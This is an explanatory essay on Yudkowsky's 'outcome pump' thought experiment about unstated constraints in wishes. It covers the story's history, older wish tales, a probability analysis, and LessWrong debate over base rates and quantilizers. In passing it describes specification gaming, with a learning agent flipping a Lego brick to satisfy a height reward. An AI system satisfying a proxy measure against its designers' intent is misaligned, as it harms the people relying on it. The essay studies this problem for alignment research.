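# The Outcome Pump: A Thought Experiment About the Unstated Constraints in Wishes

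## What is the outcome pump, and what happens in the story?

The outcome pump is an imaginary device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so its owner only experiences futures with that outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, presented it in his short essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The central character uses the pump to get his mother out of a burning building and kills her in the process. The essay is about the difference between what people ask for and what they would be content to receive. Writers on the risks of AI have kept using the example, although the pump has no mind.

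GreaterWrong (2007), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, dates the essay to 24 November 2007. It first appeared on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. On the *Overcoming Bias* page of his own website, Yudkowsky recalls posting to the blog daily about human rationality from August 2007 to May 2009, because he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his posts became the seed material for LessWrong in February 2009, and most readers now find the essay there. He describes the posts as heavily interdependent, and this one relies on neighbouring posts for arguments it mentions only briefly. In the later book edition, it is the eighth of ten essays in a part called *Fragile Purposes*.

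The device is older than the essay. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky traces it to an unfinished science fiction story of his. The plot depended on a physical effect that worked across time and narrowly limited what could happen. If event C had to happen, then so did B, which came before it, and A, which led to B. This happened without planning or evolution. Until then, Yudkowsky had known of two things that produce wildly improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, and had thought of them as opposites. The effect in his story was a third, and it prompted him to look for what all three had in common.

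His answer was the idea of an optimiser, which is any process, with or without a mind, that steers the world towards outcomes ranking high by some criterion. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* he explains it with a car. Putting a car's parts together at random will almost certainly not produce something that travels, so a working car is an extremely improbable arrangement of those parts. Optimisers can produce such arrangements. Human engineers do it by thinking, while natural selection reliably produces efficient replicators without any thought. Yudkowsky calls the label an approximation in both cases, since neither people nor evolution has fully consistent preferences.

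### The rules of the device

The pump is not sentient. It contains a tiny time machine and some sensors. To get heads on a coin flip, for example, the owner points the sensors at the coin, sets the time machine to keep resetting until they register heads, and flips. The owner sees the coin come up heads and remembers no earlier flips that came up tails because, according to the physicists in the story, any future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens. Yudkowsky adds that the owner is therefore not killing any versions of himself.

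Any proposition the owner can enter will somehow come true, within two limits. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the proposition is too unlikely, the time machine will suffer a spontaneous mechanical failure before the outcome occurs. The pump only selects among events that could have happened anyway, and when the requested outcome is unlikely enough, the most likely of those events is a mechanical failure.

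So far, the device always resets unless the coin lands heads. Owners can also make graded demands through what Yudkowsky calls the future function, which gives each possible outcome a reset probability, the chance that the pump undoes that outcome. If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds that a fair coin ends up tails are 99 to 1. Graded demands are useful to people who want as much of something as they can get but do not know how much is available. Yudkowsky's example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. Its owner gives every payout a very high reset probability, but makes it slightly lower for $100 than for $10, and so on upwards. The payout will then tend to be as large as possible, without the owner having to name a figure.

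### The rescue

In the essay, the reader is the main character, whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The character uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, and nobody is around to hear the character shout. But the character has an outcome pump in their pocket.

The pump does not accept English, so he has to specify the wish using its 3D scanners, which cover the area nearby, and its built-in pattern matching. He holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders and tells the pump to match it. He then selects her whole body using object contiguity, the fact that her head and shoulders are joined to the rest of her. He defines the future function so that the reset probability falls as she gets further from the centre of the building. He cries "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck, and presses Enter.

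He has entered a specification, which is the explicit statement of a goal that someone gives to an optimiser. It consists of a body and a distance. The machine cannot receive the words he shouts, so they are not part of the specification.

For a moment nothing seems to happen. He looks around for a fire engine, or at least a strong, fast runner who might carry her out. Then the gas main under the building explodes. As the structure breaks apart, he glimpses his mother's shattered body flying high into the air, rapidly getting farther from the building's former centre.

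The pump has a safety feature for such occasions, an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button. This is meant to make the pump extremely unlikely to bring about anything upsetting enough to make someone press it, and no user can remember ever having done so. The son has barely started to reach for the button when a flaming wooden beam drops out of the sky and crushes him, an outcome that also scores very high in the future function he defined.

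Yudkowsky then supposes that the son adds a patch to the wish, a clause that rules out one bad way of fulfilling it. The son forbids explosions by giving a reset probability of about 1 to any outcome in which the building's materials are spread over too large a volume. The building stays in one piece, but his mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

*Value is Complex and Fragile* quotes much of the original story but retells it differently. In this version, the son has a Regret Button that rolls back time, and he presses it more than a dozen times. He finally asks for his mother to be sitting comfortably in the chair next to him, unharmed, within ten minutes. Thirteen firemen rush the house at once. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries. None of these events occur in Yudkowsky's essay, where the son dies before he can press the button.

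### What the wish left out

A passer-by whom the son had begged for help might have gone in or pretended not to hear, but would not have thought of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky thinks the wish sounds much safer than it is because people never consider plans they would rate as extremely bad, so they do not notice that their words allow those plans.

He compares this to a mistake made by some early biologists, who held that if selection favoured groups with small populations, individual animals would evolve to hold back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. In hindsight, a cannibal obviously leaves more offspring under that pressure than an animal that gives up chances to breed. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

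If anyone had asked the son, he would have insisted that his mother come out alive. That is an unstated constraint, a condition the wisher would demand but left out of the wish. Ordinary requests are full of them, but we notice them only when a helper is unusually literal. *Value is Complex and Fragile* gives an everyday example in which a man named Niel asks a virtual assistant (a human working from India) to find him a bike to buy that day. She sends him bikes for sale all over the world. He tells her that it has to be in Oxford, and she sends a list of mostly expensive ones. He asks for something cheap and gets children's bikes. He asks for a cheap bike in Oxford that fits an adult man, and she finds several in need of repair. Every list met the conditions he had given so far. Most people would have assumed the others without being told, just as most people who ask for a cake recipe don't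 need a warning against squid or gamma radiation.

The same difficulty appears in more recent and more technical work. For example, the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats specifying desirable goals for AI systems as a fundamental problem, because a foolproof account of what is unacceptable might have to list an exponentially large number of behaviours.

### Three kinds of genie, two conclusions

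Yudkowsky frames the story by sorting genies, by which he means anything that grants wishes, into three kinds. A person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" to the first kind, no wish is safe with the second, and the third is not very powerful or intelligent. The essay does not return to the third kind. After the building explodes, he places the pump among the genies for which no wish is safe.

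He argues that the son wanted his mother to go on living but wished for her to get further from the centre of the building. Adding her survival to the wish would not be enough, because the son also cares about her health, her state of mind and much else. Nor could he simply write out everything he cares about. His brain does not store a statement that blowing up a burning building with his mother inside is a bad idea. He reaches that judgement by imagining the explosion, foreseeing that she would die, and not wanting her to. If he tried to record all such judgements in advance, the wish would become a giant lookup table with a verdict for every path that events could take.

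The wisher cannot foresee every path. A nuclear weapon would put his mother farther from the building than a gas main explosion does. A more powerful genie might fling her out of the Solar System, and a more intelligent one might do something no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky compares the task to programming a chess computer by typing in a move for every possible position, and adds that real life is far more complicated than chess. The wisher also cannot predict which of his values a given path will involve. Those values have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all his judgements, but that program could still be very long.

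Yudkowsky's first conclusion from this is that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He applies it to the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to draft wishes without loopholes. The essay opens with the project's wish for immortality, which includes clauses about healing rates and permitted days of illness per year. He considers the project futile, except as an illustration of how not to think about genies.

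The second conclusion is that a safe genie would work, which the essay defines as one that applies all of the wisher's own standards of judgement. The son could tell such a genie to do what he should wish for, but he wouldn't need to tell it anything. Yudkowsky calls wishing "superfluous" with a safe genie. A genie with the son's values would already prefer his mother alive to dead and unhurt to burned, and would get her out for that reason.

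The story raises two questions, and much of the later argument about it comes from confusing them. The first is how much a wish must contain before it is safe to hand over, and whether anyone could write that much down. The second is whether the danger comes instead from giving the wish to a machine that cannot understand it. The pump cannot process English and has no concept of a mother, whereas a human rescuer given the same few words would have known what the son meant. Yudkowsky observes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that people can talk about an AI realising that its goals are not what its programmers meant, but that such talk does not apply to something like an outcome pump. In a preface added in May 2024 to the essay that tells the story, he also denies that the example is literally about AI.

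## How does the pump differ from older stories of wishes that go wrong?

People have told stories about disastrous wishes for thousands of years. In most of them, the harm comes from one or more of three sources: a granter who means ill, a granter who takes words literally, or a wisher who forgot to mention something. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump keeps only the third.

In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the king asks the god Bacchus to make everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus bears him no malice; he owes Midas a favour and is sorry that Midas did not choose better. He doesn't misread the wish either, since Midas does ask for everything. But Midas did not think to make an exception for food, so his bread and wine turn to gold.

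The apprentice in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797) enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is out, then cannot remember the word that stops it. The broom follows the order literally and without malice, but the order has no stopping point. By the time the house is flooding, the apprentice knows which condition he left out but cannot add it.

W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) is harder to classify. A father wishes on a dried paw for £200, and gets it as a payment from his son's employer after factory machinery kills the son. The father left out an obvious condition and received exactly the sum he asked for. But a holy man had put a spell on the paw to teach people that meddling with fate brings sorrow, so a reader can blame the spell. This tale is also the closest to the pump in how wishes come true. The sergeant major who brought the paw from India says its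 wishes are granted so naturally that you could put them down to coincidence, and the pump's exploding gas main could be explained the same way.

### Wiener's bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied such tales to automation long before the pump. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that many of them assume magic to be "literal-minded". He listed the apprentice, the monkey's paw and the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie from its prison. The fisherman is a poor example because his genie acts from malice, having vowed to kill him before he asked for anything.

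Wiener's own examples involve machines, not magic. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns from war games may sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Neither machine is hostile or misunderstands its instructions. Each pursues a score that, like the son's future function, leaves out most of what its owners care about.

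Wiener was at least as worried about speed. He reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, and he feared that people would understand what such machines were doing only when it was too late to act. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." A more attentive owner could have saved the bottle factory, but the pump's owner cannot intervene, because he experiences only a future that the pump has already accepted and finds out what he asked for when it happens.

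### Devils, golems and contracts

Yudkowsky had written about wishes six years before the essay. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long proposal for designing a benevolent AI, divided the traditional misreadings into "diabolic" and "golemic". A djinn or devil resents taking orders and chooses whichever reading suits it, so a man who wishes for long life becomes a Galápagos tortoise. A golem, a made creature that follows instructions, simply fails to understand what its maker meant. It digs a ditch ten miles long, or polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. (He took both golem examples from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*.)

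He pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. Interpretations that fit both the letter and the spirit of the wish lie close together in the middle, while those around the edge fit only the letter. The devil's inclinations push its choice towards the edge. The golem can't tell the middle from the edge, so it chooses more or less at random.

Yudkowsky thought most fears of this sort came from imagining AIs as resentful people. He complained that far too much of the non-technical debate consisted of carefully worded wishes with endless subclauses. He pointed out that when we decide to cross a street, we don't worry that we will take "crossing" to mean paving it over. A mind can be trusted to interpret the wishes it forms itself, so he wanted an AI that would form the same wishes as its makers without needing orders. He reached a similar conclusion about safe genies in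 2007.

The pump fits neither of his categories. Devils and golems both choose a bad reading of ambiguous words, but the son's future function has only one reading because distance from the centre of the building is a number. The pump takes no instructions in English, so it also avoids a film plot that Yudkowsky had made fun of in 2001, in which an AI parses spoken English without help but disastrously misinterprets its instructions.

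The Open-Source Wish Project wrote the kind of carefully worded wishes that Yudkowsky complained about, and numbered its drafts like software. He quotes version 1.1 of its wish for immortality, which reads like a contract with someone who will cheat if he can. The wisher asks to live "in the locations of my choice", presumably so that no genie can seal him inside a mountain for ever, and in an "apparently normal" version of his current body, which would rule out life as a brain in a jar. This is a sensible way to write a wish for a devil, since each clause prevents one way of cheating.

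In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky parodies the style with a wish to rescue the wisher's mother from a burning building. The wisher asks for the woman who shares half his genes and gave birth to him to be outside the boundaries of the nearest building on fire. He then rules out exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to bring out the body. One reader suggested that the project work on a wish for an unsafe genie to behave like a safe one. Another replied that anyone who could rigorously define safety would already have solved the problem.

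### Other devices that select futures

The pump's mechanism resembles that of thiotimoline, an imaginary chemical that Isaac Asimov introduced in a spoof scientific article in 1948. Thiotimoline dissolves just before someone adds water. Once it has dissolved, water must reach it, so experimenters who try to withhold the water risk a flood or a storm that soaks the chemical anyway.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay noticed that thiotimoline, a fictional chemical that dissolves just before water is added, would make a workable outcome pump. Suppose the son resolves to pour water on it only if his mother gets out safely. If he then sees it dissolve, he can expect either a rescue or a hurricane. He hopes the water will stand for his approval, but the chemical reacts to any water, including rain. He can still get the storm instead of his mother, even though the chemical is neither malicious nor literal-minded.

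Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a closer parallel to the pump. In *Time Travel and Computing* (1991), he imagined computer circuits with a component that sends signals slightly back in time. He published the article in the magazine *Extropy* in July 1992.

One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list. A box compares the length of an input tour with a limit that the user sets with a knob. If the tour is within the limit, the box outputs the same tour. If it is too long, the box outputs the next tour in some fixed order. The time component then sends the output back in time to become the input. This loop is consistent only if the input and output match, which requires a tour within the limit. When the user switches the machine on, such a tour appears at once, as if by an extraordinary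 coincidence. If no tour is short enough, the machine hangs in an undecided state. The user can find the shortest tour by lowering the limit to the point where answers stop appearing.

Moravec also expected that any attempt to create a paradox would run into some odd accident, "perhaps one disabling your time machine". The pump fails in much the same way when its owner asks for something too unlikely. Yudkowsky's essay does not mention Moravec, and the similarity doesn't prove that Moravec influenced it.

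Nobody gets hurt by Moravec's machine, and I think the reason lies in the problem he gives it.

Someone who wants the shortest tour cares only about its length, so the test in the box contains the entire wish, whereas the son's test contains only a small part of what he wishes for.

### What each removal gains

The pump has no malice, so a reader cannot reply that the son needed a kinder genie or a better lawyer. Jacobs's readers can blame the holy man, but nobody in Yudkowsky's story wants the mother dead. She dies as a side effect of being moved a long way quickly. Mindless selection can still look cruel. *Timecrimes*, an essay on the 2007 Spanish film of that name, describes the hero's self-consistent time loop as the work of "a malicious god", although the plot contains only people and a time machine. Whether the pump would tend towards such outcomes depends on how it weights possible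 futures.

When a story's wish is spoken, readers can look for the ambiguous phrase and imagine correcting it. The pump doesn't use language, so the son could not have fixed his wish by speaking more clearly. Its scanners pick out the right woman, and she does get further from the building. The mistake came earlier, when the son gave the pump a distance he could measure in place of his concern for her life.

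The most useful change from the older stories is that the pump has no mind. We expect a helper with a mind to know better, and if he doesn't, we call him stupid or cruel. Neither complaint makes sense for a device that resets time. Readers also find it harder to assume that the pump shares their sense of which plans are unthinkable. They can blame only the wish and the way the pump selects among futures. But a device with no mind cannot show what would happen if the granter did understand the son, a limitation that critics later emphasized.

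### Two retellings

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute, retold the story in 2012 in *Value is Complex and Fragile*. He offered the pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a "super-butler" that does whatever people ask. When he quoted Yudkowsky's line about the only safe genie, he replaced "genie" with "AI" in square brackets.

Muehlhauser also restored spoken wishes. In his version, the son says his later wishes aloud and the pump acts on them. One of these wishes includes the definition of a mother that Yudkowsky wrote as a parody. Spoken wishes make it easier to suspect that the pump has misunderstood the son. Muehlhauser encourages this suspicion by warning, just before he introduces the pump, that a mind that did not evolve with us would lack our common sense and "wouldn't know what not to do." The original story doesn't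 depend on the machine lacking this knowledge.

The YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version, also called *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, on 27 September 2023. Yudkowsky approved its small changes to his text. The film opened a series on outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what its designers want. According to an abstract of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the story's moral is that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that pursues goals as complicated as our own values.

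The channel's follow-up film compared machine-learning agents to weaker outcome pumps. In one example, researchers wanted an agent to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. Like the son, the researchers had specified a measurement, and there was an easier way to satisfy it than the one they had in mind.

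## How does the pump choose a future, and would it really blow up the building?

Whether the gas main explodes depends on how likely each future was before the son pressed Enter and how strongly his future function favours one future over another. The essay gives no figures for either in the burning building example, but it describes the mechanism in enough detail to work out how the two combine.

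Start with the base distribution, which is how likely each outcome would have been had nobody used the pump. Suppose outcome $i$ has base probability $p_i$ and reset probability $r_i$. On a single run of time, the chance that this outcome occurs and the pump lets it stand is $p_i(1-r_i)$. Adding up these products over all outcomes gives the acceptance rate $A$, the chance that a run stands, whatever happens in it. When a run doesn't stand, the pump resets time, and the next run has the same chances as the last. So the probability that the owner ends up with outcome $i$ is

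$$p_i(1-r_i)\left[1+(1-A)+(1-A)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{p_i(1-r_i)}{A}=\frac{p_i(1-r_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-r_j)}$$

An outcome's weight is one minus its reset probability. The probability that the pump produces a given outcome is that outcome's base probability times its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all outcomes.

The physicists in the story say that a future containing a reset never happens, so there is no actual sequence of runs. We still get the same formula if we throw out every future with a reset and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Statisticians do this on computers and call it rejection sampling.

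The rule gives the same result as Yudkowsky's coin example. A 99% reset probability gives heads a weight of 0.01, and a 1% reset probability gives tails a weight of 0.99. Both sides of a fair coin have the same base probability, so the odds are 99 to 1 for tails. But if the coin normally landed heads 99 times in 100, the same settings would only make heads and tails equally likely.

The money machine favors larger payouts, but not always enough to make them likely. Yudkowsky suggests reset probabilities of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, so the chances of avoiding a reset are one in 100 million and one in 10 million. This raises the odds of getting $100 rather than $10 by a factor of ten. If the machine would ordinarily pay $10 a thousand times as often as $100, its owner will still get $10 about 99% of the time. The payout will tend to be as high as possible, as Yudkowsky writes,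 only if the chance of avoiding a reset rises faster with the payout than the payout's ordinary probability falls.

### Why the machine sometimes breaks first

The same formula explains why mechanical failure limits the pump. A broken time machine can't reset anything, so any future in which it breaks has a weight of 1. If the chance of a breakdown is larger than the wish's acceptance rate, the pump will probably break.

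Suppose the pump breaks once in a billion uses (an invented figure). The owner can safely ask for 20 heads in a row, because the chance of that is about one in a million, making it about 950 times more likely than a breakdown. If he asks for 50 heads in a row, a breakdown is about a million times more likely than success. Similarly, if the sensors sometimes report heads when the coin shows tails, a sufficiently improbable wish will mostly produce false reports.

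This creates a trade-off that the essay doesn't mention. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the odds between payouts unchanged but changes their odds against a breakdown. With Yudkowsky's settings, a machine that would certainly have paid $10 has an acceptance rate of only one in 100 million, so a pump that would otherwise break once in a billion uses breaks about one time in eleven. The owner could keep the factor of ten and make breakdowns negligible again by setting the reset probability to 90% for $10 and zero for $100. But no weight can exceed 1, so he could not then favour $1,000 over $100. The wider the range of outcomes he wants to rank, the smaller the weights of the ordinary ones, and the more likely the pump is to break.

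### The burning building in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the mother has a 0.05 chance of being rescued, which would put her 30 metres from the centre of the building. The gas main has a 0.000001 chance of exploding and throwing her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays where she is.

If the son accepts any distance over 20 metres and resets every other outcome, the rescue and the explosion both have a weight of 1. Their base probabilities then decide the odds, which favour the rescue by 50,000 to 1. If he instead uses an open-ended score whose weight grows tenfold with every 10 metres, the explosion gets 10 million times the weight of the rescue, because it takes his mother 70 metres further. Its base probability is still 50,000 times lower, so the odds now favour the explosion by 200 to 1.

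Both settings fit the essay's description, which is only that the reset probability falls as she gets further away. So do many others:

| How the weight depends on distance | Explosion's weight relative to the rescue's | More likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same for any distance over 20 m | 1 | Rescue, 50,000 to 1 |
| Proportional to distance | 3.3 | Rescue, 15,000 to 1 |
| Grows tenfold every 20 m | About 3,200 | Rescue, 16 to 1 |
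| Grows tenfold every 10 m | 10,000,000 | Explosion, 200 to 1 |

Yudkowsky uses the proportional setting for the money machine, where ten times the money gets ten times the weight. If the son had copied it, the building would almost certainly not have exploded. To get the explosion from these base probabilities, he needs a weight that grows at least tenfold every 15 metres or so.

A breakdown is also most likely with the steep setting. If 100 metres gets a weight of 1, the acceptance rate is about one in a million. A pump that breaks once in 100,000 uses would therefore break about ten times as often as it blew up the building, and the mother would be back to her original 5% chance. With the 20-metre threshold, the acceptance rate is 5%, and the same pump would almost never break.

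A threshold works better than an open-ended score because extra distance doesn't count once the mother is far enough away. Among the futures that meet the threshold, the pump still favours the most likely one. With an open-ended score, each additional metre can make up for a lower base probability, so the pump favours whatever freak event moves her furthest.

A threshold can still be fatal if the son sets it in the wrong place. If he asks for 50 metres, only the explosion in the example meets it. He also needs a deadline. Suppose his mother has a 0.9 chance of dying inside and being carried out the next day. Without a deadline, this counts as leaving the building and is 18 times as likely as the rescue, so the wish can go wrong without anything improbable happening.

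### The objection from base rates

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of reasoning against *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in the essay's comments. He argued that people get rescued from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl them out, so the pump will only produce an explosion if the future function strongly favours it, and even a 99% reset probability isn't enough. He concluded that the essay is wrong to treat every wish as unsafe, since only wishes with a very low prior probability are.

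He gave two future functions to show the difference. One accepts any future in which the mother is more than 100 metres away after five seconds and gives all others a reset probability of 0.999999. He thought this might well cause something weird. The other checks her distance after 20 minutes and gives futures that fail this test a reset probability of only 0.999. He thought this one would probably save her.

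The invented numbers support his claim if we assume that 20 minutes is enough for rescuers to take her past the 100-metre mark and that the explosion throws her slightly beyond it. With the five-second wish, the explosion has a one-in-a-million chance and a weight of 1, while her staying in the building is almost certain but has a weight of one in a million. The explosion therefore happens about half the time, and otherwise nothing happens. With the 20-minute wish, a rescue is about 50 times as likely as her staying inside and 50,000 times as likely as the explosion.

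Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, initially replied that the essay is about wishes made to a hostile granter, since it opens with the Open-Source Wish Project. He also said the essay doesn't specify what the pump samples from. A pump might favour futures that move the least matter or use the least energy, or it might have "a complicated alien set of preferences" to satisfy along with the wish.

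Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, noted that the essay rules out active subversion, because the device just reruns time until the condition holds, which amounts to sampling from some prior probability distribution. Ngo thought Yudkowsky could be wrong to claim that this is as dangerous as a malicious genie. He expected that some relatively simple future function would make the pump fairly safe. Habryka reread the essay and agreed that it specifies this mechanism, but he did not accept Ngo's conclusion because he doubted that the base distribution resembles the son's idea of what usually happens in fires.

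### What the base probabilities describe

The invented 5% chance of rescue could mean that the son doesn't know whether a fire engine is on its way. It could also mean that whether an engine arrives depends on chance events that haven't happened yet. The son need not care which is true while he waits, but the difference matters a great deal for the pump.

If a coin has already landed under a cup, someone who hasn't looked should give heads a probability of 50%. But if the time machine can only take him back to a moment after the coin landed, he will see the same face after every reset. In the essay, the owner sets the machine before flipping the coin, which avoids this problem.

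The fire engine is more like the coin under the cup, because whether it will arrive in time is mostly settled already. If one set out two minutes ago, the rescue is nearly certain and the son doesn't need a pump. If nobody has called the fire brigade, almost no run of luck starting now will bring an engine in time, and the base probability of rescue might be one in a trillion. If the probability of an explosion is still one in a million, the pump is then a million times more likely to produce the explosion than the rescue, even with the cautious 20-metre wish, unless the machine breaks first. The son's estimate of 5% may be reasonable as an average over both cases, but the pump can't draw on his uncertainty.

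Habryka argued that in a classical universe, where the present completely fixes the future, resetting time would replay the same events forever, so he supposed that the pump relies on quantum randomness. He thought large events are nearly deterministic even with that randomness, so he expected any visible change to require an astronomically unlikely accident. His best approximation was that particles would move the smallest distance needed to satisfy the wish, which he thought would favour an explosion over a fire brigade that arrives five minutes early. He added that he couldn't prove this and didn't trust his own reasoning about probabilities that small.

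Ngo accepted the point about quantum randomness but disagreed about what the smallest change would be. He thought the pump would more likely corrupt its own sensors, or it might act on a brain, where small changes can have large effects, and make the firemen come sooner or the mother jump. Another reply noted that neurons are tiny compared with the hole in a gas pipe that an explosion would need. Habryka answered that he had something subtler in mind, such as very local increases in temperature that set off a chain reaction. Kwa said he had been thinking of quantum randomness all along and that his argument still worked, unless the building was more or less bound to kill the mother or already likely to explode.

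The disagreement led Kwa to post two questions on LessWrong in January 2024. In *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election?*, he asked whether an otherwise omniscient forecaster could name the winner of a US presidential election more than four years away with over 99.9% confidence. Kwa thought not, because radioactive decays shift particles by a few nanometres and chaotic systems amplify the shifts. In weather, for example, a disturbance roughly doubles every four days. Habryka thought a forecaster who could see every large-scale pattern in the world would be well over 99.9% confident.

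Many of those who replied agreed with Kwa. One calculated that two inches of rain on Okaloosa County, Florida, on election day in 2000 would have moved the margin 634 votes towards Al Gore. Gore lost the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, put the chance that the election depends on "random-ish things" at 10% or more, and the chance that a re-roll of quantum randomness would then change the result at 1% or more. Multiplying the two gives at least 0.1%, the figure in dispute.

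But four years is too long for a woman in a burning building. If a disturbance in the weather doubles every four days, it grows by only about a quarter of 1% in 20 minutes, so the son needs something that amplifies disturbances much faster.

Gas might amplify a tiny change into a large one. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* considers a one-metre cube containing one mole of argon, about 600 billion trillion atoms, in which a single atom is moved by one angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre. Kwa thought a forecaster who knew everything except the direction of that move couldn't say with even 51% confidence which half of the box would contain more atoms 20 seconds later. Habryka expected better than 99.999% accuracy, because with so many atoms some structure ought to survive.

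One reply used a published estimate of how fast such disturbances grow to find that the nudge would reach its maximum effect in about a tenth of a second. Habryka's strongest case was standing sound waves, which involve the whole box and barely change when one atom is displaced. Byrnes's kind of arithmetic doesn't settle that case, because the answer depends on how quickly the waves fade. Still, a tenth of a second is a small fraction of 20 seconds, so Kwa seems to have the stronger argument.

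This doesn't obviously help his case against the essay. A fire is full of hot, turbulent gas. If tiny disturbances in gas grow within a fraction of a second, the exact path of the flames may be among the least settled things near the son, while the location of the nearest fire engine is among the most settled. In that case, quantum randomness would give the pump many fires to choose from but very few rescues. Neither post tests this idea, which also depends on whether the flames could reach the gas main.

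The essay's text doesn't fit the quantum reading very well either. Yudkowsky jokes that a powerful enough pump might have aliens turn up at the right moment. As one reader observed, aliens who arrive today must have set out long ago, so no chance event after the son pressed Enter could have sent them. The pump would have to select among different pasts as well as different futures. That fits the unfinished story Yudkowsky took the device from, in which a fixed event also fixed the events leading up to it. The reader concluded that the pump is magic and samples from what the user *should* expect, given what he has seen. Under that reading, the 5% and Kwa's objection both stand.

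Physics has a similar rule. In 2011 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, and his colleagues published a model of time travel based on postselection, which means keeping only the runs of an experiment that end in a chosen result. In their model, histories that contradict themselves have zero probability, and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up to total one. They imitated such a loop in the laboratory by making photons interfere, in effect, with their earlier states and discarding the runs that didn't satisfy the loop's condition. No photon travelled in time, and the experimenters still had to live through the runs they discarded. The model only requires histories to be consistent, so it doesn't show which futures a real outcome pump would select in a burning building.

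### Is the wish at fault, or the sampler?

Ngo thought the argument about base distributions weakened the parable, at least somewhat. He wrote that if someone builds a machine that samples from a bizarre, inhuman distribution and gets bizarre results, "the problem is not really about your wish any more". Habryka replied that this was roughly how he read the essay, and that physics itself is such a distribution, as are many others that one might sample from.

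The formula supports both of them up to a point, because it multiplies the two things they were arguing about, the son's weights and the world's base probabilities. With a 20-metre threshold, the same wish saves his mother if the base distribution contains plausible rescues, but may kill her if it contains only accidents. In a sense, a passer-by who hears the son shout also has a base distribution, made up of the things people do when someone needs help, which almost never include blowing up the building.

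So Yudkowsky's claim that no wish is safe with the pump is stronger than his description of the device justifies. Some short wishes would be reasonably safe on some base distributions. But nobody can tell from the wish alone whether it is safe, and the son can't judge because he doesn't know what his machine samples from.

### Quantilizers

Kwa remarked that Yudkowsky wrote the essay before anyone knew about quantilizers. Jessica Taylor introduced them in a paper for a 2016 workshop while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

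A maximiser takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the things a human trader might do. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. With $q$ at 0.1, it draws from the best 10%. With $q$ at 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

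This gives a guarantee about harm that nobody thought to measure. Discarding all but a fraction $q$ of the distribution can make each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $c(a)$ be the true cost of action $a$, which can be anything as long as it isn't negative. Then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

where $p$ is the base distribution and $P$ is what the quantilizer does. If a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market, a quantilizer with $q$ at 0.1 has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, and its designers don't need to know what a crash is. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best one can do under this constraint. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this theorem as the important part of her work: if all you know about the true cost is that the base policy keeps it within bounds, you can't beat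 a quantilizer.

The same kind of bound applies to the pump. No weight exceeds 1, so the formula cannot multiply an outcome's probability by more than $1/A$, where $A$ is the acceptance rate. With the son's 20-metre threshold, $A$ is about 0.05, so no outcome can become more than 20 times as likely as it was. The chance of an explosion rises from one in a million to one in 50,000, which is still too small to justify leaving his mother in the fire. With the steep score, $A$ is about one in a million, and the explosion becomes nearly certain.

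This is the most exact form of Kwa's objection, and it also shows the objection's limits. The bound is relative to the base distribution, so it doesn't ensure safety when that distribution is already dangerous or when nobody knows what it is. A quantilizer's designer can pick actions that people have tried, but the son has to take whatever distribution comes with the pump. A factor of 20 is tolerable for a one-in-a-million explosion in one building but might not be for a disaster that could kill everyone. This matters for any attempt to grant safe limited wishes by optimising only mildly.

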